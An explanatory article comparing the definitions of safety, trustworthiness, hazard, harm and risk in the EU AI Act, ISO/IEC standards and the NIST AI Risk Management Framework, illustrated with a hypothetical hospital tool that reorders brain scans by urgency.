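# How the EU AI Act, ISO standards and the NIST framework define safety and other properties of trustworthy AI

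## The three frameworks and their basic terms

The European Union's AI Act, the trustworthiness documents of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are all meant for people who build, buy or check artificial intelligence systems. All three use the words *safety*, *accuracy* and *robustness*, but with meanings that only partly overlap. A manufacturer that misreads the AI Act may sell a product unlawfully, whereas misreading the NIST framework usually breaks no rule. An assessor therefore needs to know which document a word comes from, and how binding that document is, before measuring anything.

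### Legal force and current state

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. Most of its technical duties apply only to *high-risk AI systems*, and a company that breaches the duties on these systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, for instance in recruitment or border control. Annex I lists older EU product laws, including those on medical devices, and an AI system can also be high-risk because of its role in a product that one of these laws covers.

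The definitions in Article 3 have applied since 2 February 2025, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by sixteen months to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and by twelve months to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. In the recitals, the numbered reasons at the front of an EU law, the legislators blame late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. The regulation also rewrote the definition of a safety component, so copies of the Act from before July 2026 contain the old definition.

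Under a transitional rule in the EU AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk requirements start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so later units of the same design are also exempt. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. An assessor of hospital software in 2029 may therefore find that the requirements do not bind its maker, and should record the date of first sale early on.

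Documents from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are voluntary unless a law refers to them or a contract adopts them. For example, a hospital may make compliance with a standard a condition of purchase. The two bodies share a committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its working group 13 handles trustworthiness for information technology in general, and its subcommittee SC 42 handles AI.

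| Document | Subject | Group | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 | Trustworthiness vocabulary | Working group 13 | Published |
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | AI concepts and terminology | SC 42 | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020 | Overview of trustworthiness in AI | SC 42 | Published |
| ISO/IEC 31303 | Overview of trustworthiness in information technology | Working group 13 | Draft ballot |
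| ISO/IEC 31310-1 | Trustworthiness ontology (a formal map of the concepts) | Working group 13 | Early draft |

The letters before an ISO document's number indicate its type. "TR" marks a technical report, such as ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence*, which contains information but no requirements, so nobody can comply with it in the strict sense. "TS" marks a technical specification, which the committee has agreed on but which does not yet have the standing of a full international standard.

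ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), numbered TS 5723, is a short compiled vocabulary. Its entries for individual characteristics come from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies and were chosen because they seemed to fit best. The entry for accuracy comes from ISO 17572-1, a standard on location references for map databases. The entry for controllability comes from ISO/IEC 22989, with "an AI system" changed to "a system". Integrity has two entries, one about unauthorised changes to data and one about accuracy and completeness, so anyone who cites TS 5723 for that word has to specify which. ISO/IEC (2022) list the document at the close of a periodic review, after which members confirm, revise or withdraw it.

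Working group 13 does not treat the terminology as finished. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), the group's status page from October, its main project, 31303, has reached the ballot on a draft international standard. National standards bodies vote at this stage, and the wording can still change. In September 2026 the group also decided to set up one subgroup to look for possible vocabulary gaps between its own projects, and another to find out whether users need guidelines for putting trustworthiness into practice. Differences between ISO/IEC terms and those of the AI Act fall outside the first subgroup's task.

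NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in January 2023, after Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It is voluntary guidance for any sector and any use of AI, and NIST issues no certificate for following it. The framework's core consists of four functions, which roughly mean assigning responsibility (*govern*), describing the system and its setting (*map*), testing the system (*measure*) and acting on the results (*manage*).

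This framework is also changing. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST probably uses about as broadly as "AI", since its topic page for the field, *Super intelligence* (2017), covers research, testing, guidelines and standards in general, with pictures of health care, cars and manufacturing. The four functions reappear in the draft's accompanying diagram. Until NIST adopts a final text, version 1.0 remains the edition to cite, by number.

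### How the frameworks depend on one another

NIST borrowed much of its vocabulary from ISO and IEC. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the NIST framework's chapter on what makes an AI system trustworthy, quotes its definitions of reliability, robustness and safety from TS 5723. It also quotes the definition of accuracy, but drops the opening words "measure of". The framework's description of an AI system adapts wording from 22989 and from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

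TS 5723 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances. NIST quotes this definition and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should also behave in ways that minimise potential harm to people. An assessor who tests a system against the TS 5723 definition has therefore covered only part of what NIST expects.

The AI Act depends on standards in another way, because its requirements are general. For instance, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. The legislators left the technical detail to European standards, which the European standardisation organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Those organisations can adopt an ISO/IEC text as a European standard, and the Commission has two liaison representatives in working group 13, so some ISO/IEC vocabulary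 may well enter the European standards. But a standard cannot override the law it supports, so where an ISO/IEC definition differs from Article 3 of the Act, Article 3 determines the legal duty.

### An example: sorting hospital scans

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans a year and 100 of them show something urgent, such as bleeding in the brain. A company offers the hospital an AI tool that examines each new scan and moves the ones it rates as urgent to the front of the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, and the tool changes only the order.

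Without the tool, radiologists read 85 of the 100 urgent scans in time and 15 too late. These 15 late readings are the baseline for judging the tool. They make up 15% of the urgent scans but only 0.15% of all scans, so a report that gives one percentage without naming the group can make the same 15 cases seem alarming or negligible. The figure counts delayed readings, some of which will not harm the patient.

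### Hazard

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the two organisations wrote for committees that draft safety standards, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage. An urgent scan at the back of the queue is a hazard because the patient may get worse while waiting. A hazard can exist before anyone installs any AI, as here, where 15 urgent scans a year already wait too long.

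The tool may reduce that hazard but introduce a new one. Radiologists who come to rely on the ranking might stop checking the list for worrying cases, and an urgent scan with a low rank would then wait longer than it does today. An assessor who looks only for software faults could miss this, because the software may be working exactly as its maker described. The AI Act does not define hazard and starts from risk instead.

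### Trustworthiness

ISO/IEC define *trustworthiness* as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders are the people and organisations with an interest in the system. A result is verifiable if someone can measure it or demonstrate it with objective evidence. If the hospital expects fewer than 15 late readings a year, it can check this by comparing reading times before and after installation. An expectation that the tool will "support excellent care" is too vague to verify, so it doesn't count towards trustworthiness under this definition.

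Whether a tool meets the ISO/IEC definition then depends largely on whose expectations count. A manager may want a shorter average wait, while a patient mainly wants not to be forgotten at the back of the queue. The same tool could satisfy the manager and fail the patient, and the definition contains no rule for choosing between them. An assessment that uses the ISO/IEC term should name the stakeholders and record what each expects.

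The lists of characteristics also differ. TS 5723 gives fifteen as examples, including accuracy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and transparency. It leaves out fairness and explainability, perhaps because the vocabulary covers information technology in general. NIST's list, written for AI, has seven entries and includes both: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics, and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

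This difference would matter if the scan tool ranked most patients' scans well but those of one ethnic group badly. An assessor who worked through the fifteen examples in TS 5723 might never compare the groups unless a stakeholder had asked for it. The NIST list includes fairness, which gives an assessor a reason to compare them. NIST's wording may change, because version 1.0 explains fairness partly through "equality and equity", which is close to what the Action Plan ordered removed.

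Promoting trustworthy AI is a stated aim of the AI Act, but Article 3 does not define the term. A company can prove in law that its system meets the requirements that apply to it, but not that the system is trustworthy.

### Conformity assessment

*Conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements before it goes on sale. Some laws allow the manufacturer to carry it out alone, while others require an independent organisation, called a *notified body*, to check the work.

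If the scan tool is a medical device in a class that needs a notified body, and is also high-risk under the AI Act, its maker goes through a single assessment procedure. Under Article 43 of the Act, as amended in 2026, the maker follows the procedure in medical device law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The notified body examines the maker's quality management and the evidence on accuracy, robustness and data quality, alongside the usual evidence for a medical device. The same applies if the tool's use is also listed in Annex III.

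Notified bodies designated under medical device law can assess the AI requirements for now, provided that the authorities have checked their independence and competence. However, they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements for medical devices take effect. A manufacturer choosing a notified body today has good reason to ask whether it plans to apply.

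### Harmonised standard

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of an EU law. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the *presumption of conformity*. If such a standard set out how to test the accuracy of image-sorting software, the maker of the scan tool could follow it and point to the results. Without the standard, the maker would have to show that its own tests were adequate. An ISO/IEC document does not create this presumption by itself, even if a European organisation has adopted it, because the presumption depends on the reference in the Official Journal.

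The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. If the standard covered accuracy but not cybersecurity, the manufacturer would still need separate evidence on cybersecurity. Coverage can also determine who performs the conformity assessment. EU toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. If the toy contains a high-risk AI system, the amended Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements.

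## Comparing the definitions of safety

ISO and IEC use two main kinds of definition of safety. The first sets a limit on risk, so a system can count as safe even if it occasionally hurts someone. The second rules out dangerous states under certain conditions, however rare those states are. NIST has adopted a definition of the second kind. The AI Act does not define safety, but other EU laws contain tests of safety that can apply to the same product. An assessor has to choose which of these to apply before testing a system, because the same results can make it safe under one definition and unsafe under another.

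### Safety as a limit on risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the current edition of Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. A product is therefore safe if none of its risks exceeds that level.

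A product can therefore injure someone and still be safe, if such injuries are rare or mild enough. A product can also become unsafe without changing. Guide 51 calls for a review of the tolerable level of risk when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable, so a risk that people accepted ten years ago may now be too high.

In the first edition of the guide, ISO/IEC defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase from a 1986 guide. The switch to "not tolerable" changes little, because the current edition treats *acceptable* and *tolerable* as synonyms.

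A later clause of Guide 51 describes "safe" differently, as protection from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. The definition and this clause can lead to different conclusions when nobody knows about a hazard. Suppose the scan tool ranks all scans from one model of scanner too low, and no one has noticed. The tool is unsafe under the definition if the resulting risk is intolerable, but it could still count as safe under the later clause. The definition is the better guide here because the later clause is mainly meant to correct the popular belief that "safe" means free of all hazards.

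For the same reason, the guide discourages "safe" and "safety" as labels. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because readers may take the second as a promise that nothing can go wrong. Following this advice, the hospital would write that its tool "moves scans with suspected bleeding to the front of the queue" and avoid calling it a "safe sorting tool".

The Guide 51 definition reached the AI documents through TR 24028, the ISO/IEC overview of trustworthiness in AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology* (2022), an unaltered national edition of that report, takes its definition of safety from Guide 51 but its definition of risk from ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. The entry for safety refers readers to this definition of risk, which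 makes safety too broad. Read literally, safety becomes freedom from intolerable effects of uncertainty on any objective. On this reading, if the hospital wanted to save €50,000 a year on overtime and the tool made that saving uncertain, the tool would have a safety problem.

An assessor who cites TR 24028 for safety should also take the definitions of risk and tolerable risk from Guide 51. TR 24028 does not include tolerable risk in its list of terms. Its discussion of safety begins with the expectation that AI systems cause no unintentional harm, then quotes Guide 51's statement that every product leaves some risk. An assessor can use only the second statement as a test.

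### Safety as the absence of dangerous states

The other kind of definition comes from software engineering. In the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a standard on software life cycles, safety is the "expectation that a system does not, under defined conditions, lead to" a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2024), an entry in an online reference work on systems engineering, traces this wording to ISO/IEC 15026, a 1998 standard on the integrity of software. The definition was probably written for software whose operating conditions engineers could write down in full, which is harder to do for a tool that learned from examples.

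Several later documents reuse the sentence but change how it begins:

| Document | Opening words | What safety is |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207:2017 and TR 29119-11:2020 (testing of AI-based systems) | "expectation that a system does not" | A belief about the system |
| TS 5723:2022, clause 3.2.17 | "property of a system such that it does not" | A fact about the system |
| ISO/IEC 25010:2023 | "capability of a product", under defined conditions, to avoid | An ability of the product |
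| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | "AI systems should" not | An aim |

ISO/IEC TS 5723 takes its definition from 12207:2017 but, according to its source note, replaces "expectation that a system" with "property of a system such that it". This change can affect whether a system counts as safe. Suppose the scan tool has a date-handling fault that scrambles the queue on 29 February, and thorough tests in an ordinary year do not reveal it. Until the next leap year, everyone reasonably expects the tool to endanger nobody, so it is safe under the 12207 definition, but it was never safe under the TS 5723 definition because the fault was there from the start.

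NIST attributes its wording to TS 5723 but does not call safety a "property" or an "expectation". It puts "should" before the phrase, which makes safety a goal for developers and users, so an assessor who wants a pass or fail result has to add a criterion.

Under the TS 5723 definition, a system is safe if it does not lead to a dangerous state in any situation that meets the defined conditions. Testing can refute this with one counterexample but cannot prove it, however many good results it produces. If the tool handled all 100 urgent scans correctly in its first year, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, because a tool with that rate would handle 100 scans without a failure about one time in twenty. The definition is therefore hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC's requirement that trustworthiness be verifiable. In practice, an assessor can verify that tests found no dangerous state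 and report how many situations the tests covered.

The definition does not mention probability, but the word "endangered" implies something like it. If any remote possibility of injury counted as danger, no car or medical device would be safe, so the definition needs a threshold, which TS 5723 does not supply. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary written for systems that store electrical energy, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It adds that the system is in a safe state if no conditions that might lead to such a risk can occur. If "endangered" is likewise read as "exposed to an intolerable risk", definitions based on danger and definitions based on risk nearly agree. This reading is sensible for AI too, but neither TS 5723 nor the NIST framework adopts it, so an assessor who relies on it should state it as an assumption.

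The documents on AI have not settled on one kind of definition. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page from about 2022, compares the terms used in the subcommittee's field. It lists the Guide 51 definition of safety for TR 24028 and the 12207 definition for TR 29119-11. The page marks both as early working definitions, now deprecated, but lists no replacement from ISO/IEC 22989, the main AI vocabulary, which only names safety as an example of a characteristic of trustworthiness. A working page does not have the authority of a standard, but this one suggests that the specialists were satisfied with neither definition.

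ISO also published a new edition of the source standard, 12207, on 29 April 2026 and withdrew the 2017 edition, according to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2026). The main changes listed in the final draft, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), concern processes and key concepts, and the list does not mention the safety definition. TS 5723 prints its own wording in full, so the withdrawal does not affect it. Anyone who cites 12207 directly should give the year.

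### Safety as a product quality

ISO/IEC 25010 is a model of software quality that developers and buyers use to write requirements. The 2011 edition had no heading for safety in its model of product quality. The 2023 edition, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), made safety one of nine product characteristics, which also include reliability and security. According to a note, the definition differs from those based on freedom from unacceptable risk because it describes what a product is able to do. The note limits this ability to avoiding exposures that are "not tolerable", so the definition still includes a threshold for acceptable risk.

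What the standard adds is a breakdown into five parts, which turn an abstract property into features that someone can look for:

| Part | Meaning | Possible feature of the scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operational constraint | Staying within safe limits when a hazard arises | No scan waits longer than an hour, whatever its rank |
| Risk identification | Detecting a course of events that could expose people to unacceptable risk | The tool detects that a scan is too blurred to rank |
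| Fail safe | Going to a safe condition after a failure | The queue returns to order of arrival |
| Hazard warning | Warning early enough for someone to react | An alarm sounds before the hour is up |
| Safe integration | Staying safe when joined to other components | The ranking survives a change of hospital records system |

The standard's example of fail-safe behaviour is a traffic light that blinks red in all directions when it breaks down. The safe condition is less obvious for the scan tool. It could fall back on order of arrival, which the hospital uses today, but that leaves 15 urgent scans a year waiting too long. In a note, 25010 acknowledges that the safer behaviour is often very difficult to determine for complex systems, and recommends a hazard analysis in such cases.

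Under this model, safety is a matter of degree. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), the January draft of a companion standard, measures most of the parts as ratios. For example, an evaluator divides the number of hazards under which the product stayed within its safety limits by the number of hazards tested. If the scan tool stayed within its limits for 19 of 20 hazards, it would score 0.95. The draft sets no pass mark, because the right level depends on the product and its users. The ratio counts every hazard equally, so the one failure could be a trivial display error or a failure that kills a patient. The score is useful for comparing two versions of a tool against the same list of hazards, but it is weak evidence of safety in either of the other senses unless it is reported with the list of hazards and their severity.

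Engineers sometimes shorten *functional safety* to "safety", but the term covers only the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on its protective and control systems working correctly. The alarm in the table above could involve functional safety, but the choice of which patients to rank first generally would not.

### The missing definition in the AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act defines almost seventy terms, including "risk", which has the same meaning as in Guide 51, and "performance", the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. It does not define safety, accuracy, robustness or fairness, although the Act uses the first three in its binding requirements. The 2026 amendments did not add a definition of safety.

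The Act's stated aim fills part of the gap. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made those amendments, describe this aim as a high level of protection of "health, safety and fundamental rights". Since safety is listed beside health and rights, it presumably means something narrower than protection from every bad effect of AI. But *From Principles to Practice* (Sun, Miao and colleagues, 2024) explains safety in the AI Act as making sure that systems pose no unacceptable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This summarises what the Act protects fairly well, but as a definition of safety it is circular, and it would make a discriminatory recruitment tool "unsafe" even if the tool could injure nobody.

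Recital 27 of the AI Act comes closer to describing safety. It lists seven ethical principles for AI, including "technical robustness and safety", which it explains as developing and using AI systems so that they remain robust when problems occur, resist attempts by outsiders to alter them for unlawful purposes, and minimise unintended harm. A recital can help a court interpret the law but creates no duty of its own, and recital 27 calls the principles non-binding.

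The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by an independent expert group appointed by the European Commission, list "technical robustness and safety" as one of seven requirements. It has four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability together with reproducibility. When legislators turned the guidelines into law, they gave accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity their own article, Article 15, but left safety out of its title and put it in the aim of the whole Act.

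Article 9 of the Act sets a threshold on risk. It requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Combined with the Act's definition of risk, this requirement is close to Guide 51's definition of safety. A maker that already uses the Guide 51 definition therefore has a good starting point for Article 9, but it also needs to cover risks to fundamental rights.

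### Two tests from EU product law

Two other EU laws define when a product is safe enough, and both can apply to software. One is Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety, which has applied since December 2024. It defines a *safe product* as one that presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions. Those risks must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of consumer protection. The wording is stricter than Guide 51's, because a risk must be both acceptable and as small as the product's use allows. However, a product is not dangerous merely because a less risky one is on the market.

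The General Product Safety Regulation protects consumers, and it does not apply to risks that a more specific EU safety law covers. The scan tool would probably fall outside it, because only hospital staff use the tool and it may well be a medical device. An app that ranks photographs of moles for consumers might fall under it if medical device law did not apply. The AI Act's recitals describe the regulation as a safety net for AI products that are not high-risk.

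The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, determines who pays for damage caused by a defective product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", or that EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular patient or the manufacturer expects. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after sale and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. The last factor could weigh heavily against a tool meant to keep urgent patients from waiting.

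The directive expressly includes software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. A product can be defective because it lacks the safety that the law requires, so a breach of the AI Act may help an injured patient win a claim once the relevant requirements apply.

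### The place of safety in each framework

In the NIST framework, safety depends on validity and reliability, so a tool that ranked scans at random would fail before anyone examined its safety. NIST expects trade-offs between the characteristics and leaves the thresholds to human judgement, but it gives safety some priority, because risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough management. According to NIST, safe operation also depends partly on people, for instance on clear information for the hospital and responsible decisions by its staff, so an assessment of the software alone does not fully cover safety.

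The ISO/IEC vocabulary includes safety in an open list of example characteristics of trustworthiness. Neither TS 5723 nor TR 24028 ranks the examples, and which ones apply depends on the context. An assessor could reasonably report on the trustworthiness of a tool that sorts holiday photographs without covering safety. Omitting safety would be hard to defend for a hospital tool, since TR 24028 elsewhere calls it a critical aspect with high priority.

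Safety has a different role in the AI Act, where it is one of the purposes of the requirements. The 2026 amendments reflect this. They allow the Commission to limit particular requirements for products whose own safety laws protect health, safety or fundamental rights equally well, but they rule out any reduction in the level of protection. Under the NIST framework, a hospital may explain that it accepted slightly less safety in return for better privacy, but a maker subject to the AI Act cannot excuse an unacceptable risk to patients by pointing to excellent documentation, because the Act requires the documentation partly to show that the risk is acceptable.

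### One delayed patient

Suppose that once a year the scan tool ranks an urgent scan so low that a radiologist reads it too late, when reading scans in order of arrival would have been soon enough, and that one in ten of these delays causes lasting injury. With 100 urgent patients a year, the tool delays 1% of them and causes lasting injury to 0.1%, or one patient every ten years.

| Test | What matters | Result for the tool |
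|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | One lasting injury in ten years | Safe if that risk is tolerable |
| 12207:2017 | Whether anyone could still expect no dangerous delay | Safe at first, unsafe once the pattern is known |
| TS 5723 | Whether the delay occurred under the defined conditions | Unsafe if it did, even in years without an injury |
| ISO/IEC 25010 | Whether limits and alarms kept the patient out of danger | A rating, with no pass mark |
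| NIST framework | The wording of TS 5723, read as an aim | Short of the aim, and urgent because a patient could die |
| AI Act | Whether the maker met the requirements and the remaining risk is acceptable | No result from a definition |
| General product safety, if consumers used the tool | Whether the risk is acceptable and as small as the use allows | Unsafe if a simple alarm would have prevented the delay |
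| Product liability | Whether a patient was injured and the public could expect better | Possibly defective, but only after an injury |

Guide 51 and TS 5723 disagree the most. Nine in ten delays injure nobody, and under Guide 51 these matter only in working out the probability of harm. Under TS 5723, each one is enough to show that the system is unsafe, because a patient with an untreated bleed was in danger while the scan waited.

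The TS 5723 definition also doesn't count the patients the tool helps. If the tool brings more than one of the 15 late scans forward each year, fewer urgent patients wait too long than before, but the single new delay still makes it unsafe. Guide 51 leaves more room for comparing the tool with the process it replaces, since an evaluator may judge a risk against that of similar products or systems. A limit on risk is therefore the more informative definition for a tool that replaces a flawed manual process. The TS 5723 definition is better at making someone explain each failure.

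The maker might object that the bleeding endangered the patient and the tool did not "lead to" that state. This objection is plausible because TS 5723 contains no rule about causes, but it fails in this example because the radiologist would have read the scan in time if the scans had been read in order of arrival. The objection is much stronger for the other late scans, which would have been late even without the tool. An assessor can separate the two groups only by recording when each scan would have been read without the tool.

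### Who sets the defined conditions

The result under TS 5723 also depends on the phrase "under defined conditions". The vocabulary has no entry for the phrase and no rule about who defines the conditions. Suppose the delayed patient moved during the scan and blurred the image. The tool is safe under the conditions in the maker's manual, because the manual limits its use to sharp images and the delay therefore does not count. It is unsafe under the conditions in the hospital's purchase contract, which covers every scan the emergency department sends.

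A claim of safety must be limited to certain conditions, because no system is safe everywhere and a maker cannot fairly answer for a scanner it has never seen. But a maker that may choose the conditions freely can exclude failures as it discovers them, until the claim covers only the cases in which the tool works. If 300 of the hospital's 10,000 scans are blurred, and urgent cases are as common among them as elsewhere, the maker's condition removes about three urgent patients a year from the claim, although they remain in the queue.

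Guide 51 and EU law restrict the maker's freedom to choose these conditions. Guide 51 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Under the AI Act, the maker states the intended purpose, but Article 9 also requires it to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Both product-law tests also take foreseeable use into account. A maker can exclude blurred scans from the conditions, but it can hardly call them unforeseeable, because patients in an emergency department often move.

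A condition is most credible when something enforces it. "Sharp images only" describes how the hospital uses the tool if the tool detects blurred images and sends them to a radiologist. If the condition appears only in the manual, the tool will keep ranking blurred scans and the staff may never know. An assessment that relies on the wording of TS 5723 or NIST should record who wrote the conditions, how many of the 10,000 scans meet them, and what happens to the rest.

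## Listing the harms that count

An assessor has to list the harms that count before testing anything, because the list determines what to measure. An assessor who counts only injuries will measure how long urgent scans wait, while one who also counts loss of privacy will have to find out who can open the scans. A list written after the tests is less trustworthy, because the assessor already knows which harms the tool causes and could leave them out.

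### The three lists

Guide 51 has the shortest list. Its definition of harm, which ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces from TR 24028, covers injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, someone who loses a job or whose medical records leak has not been harmed unless illness or damage follows.

The AI Act defines risk in terms of harm but does not define harm, so readers have to infer which kinds count from other provisions. The Act's aim, stated in Article 1, is to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Article 9's duty to manage risks has the same scope. According to recital 5, harm can be material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal or economic harm.

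The NIST framework has the longest list, which includes harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. A chart in the framework sorts these into harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to people includes damage to their rights, their physical or psychological safety and their economic opportunities. Organisations can lose money or reputation, and "ecosystems" include supply chains and the global financial system as well as nature. If a local newspaper reports a fault in the scan tool and this damages the hospital's reputation but the fault affects no patient, that is a harm under the NIST framework but not under Guide 51 or the AI Act.

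### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The Act's widest list of harmful outcomes is in its definition of a *serious incident*, which makers of high-risk systems must report to the authorities. Article 3(49), which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as amended in July 2026, covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission proposes to read them:

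| Outcome in Article 3(49) | The Commission's draft reading |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Includes a condition that requires a hospital stay, impairment of a body function, and serious psychological disease |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Can include the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore |
| Breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale |
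| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property must be unusable for its purpose, with damage above 5% of the purchase price |

One of the Commission's examples of indirect harm closely resembles the scan tool case. An AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Read literally, this test compares the faulty tool with a working one, so it could cover an urgent patient whose scan would have waited too long even before the hospital bought the tool, if correct ranking would have prevented the injury.

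The definition of a serious incident is a poor checklist for risk management. It leaves out mild injuries and, under the Commission's reading, a breach of one person's rights, though Article 9 requires makers to manage both kinds of risk. It also includes damage to property, which Article 9 does not name.

Makers of medical devices also have to report less under the Act than the definition suggests. If the scan tool is a medical device, Article 73 requires its maker to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A patient's death after a delayed reading would instead fall under the reporting rules of medical device law. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty starts at the same time as the other high-risk requirements. The bank still lists the guidance as a draft.

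### A European definition of harm

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a risk management standard for the AI Act, prEN 18228, which defines harm. The May 2026 draft, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, takes its definition from Guide 51 but adds interference with fundamental rights and removes damage to property and the environment. Under the draft, damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only if it can lead to injury or to interference with rights.

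If the tool overloads and destroys a €30,000 image server, Guide 51 counts the loss as harm. The European draft counts it only if people could suffer as a result, for instance because doctors cannot open scans during an operation.

The draft also gives "safety" an unusually wide meaning. A note describes safety as protection from harm caused by the use of the AI system, and the draft counts interference with rights as harm. A leak of medical records is therefore a safety problem under the draft, whereas the Act lists fundamental rights separately from safety. An assessor who follows the draft should state which meaning applies, because readers may otherwise assume that a safety problem involves injury.

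The draft's wording could still change. DIN, the German standards body, invited comments on it until 11 November 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). For now, following the draft creates no presumption of conformity.

### Two definitions of risk

The AI Act and Guide 51 define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so risk covers only bad outcomes. How much risk an assessor finds depends on which harms are listed.

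For AI, ISO/IEC 22989 adopts ISO 31000's broader definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An effect is any deviation from what someone expected. ISO 31000 does not list harms, because anything that affects an objective can matter.

Suppose the hospital expects the tool to reduce late readings from 15 a year to 8, but the true figure could be from 4 to 12. Under ISO 31000, the possibility of 4 is a positive risk and the possibility of 12 is a negative one, even though 12 would still be an improvement on today. Under the AI Act, the risk is the chance that patients suffer injury or a breach of their rights, combined with how serious that would be, so missing the forecast is not a risk in itself.

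NIST uses parts of both definitions. It measures risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. When they are bad, risk depends on the likelihood and magnitude of harm, as in the AI Act. NIST also quotes ISO 31000's description of risk management as coordinated activities "to direct and control an organization with regard to risk".

### The organisation and the affected person

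The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has criticised the ISO 31000 definition. Its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published shortly after the Act's adoption, argues that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. Standards for the Act should address risks to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights, which the JRC regards as a fundamentally different task.

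In the earlier example, the scan tool caused one lasting injury every ten years. If the hospital's insurer pays all but €10,000 of each claim, these injuries cost the hospital an average of €1,000 a year. A manager aiming to stay within budget might rank this far below an uncertain €50,000 saving on overtime. Insurance doesn't change how often patients are injured or how badly, so the risk under the AI Act stays the same.

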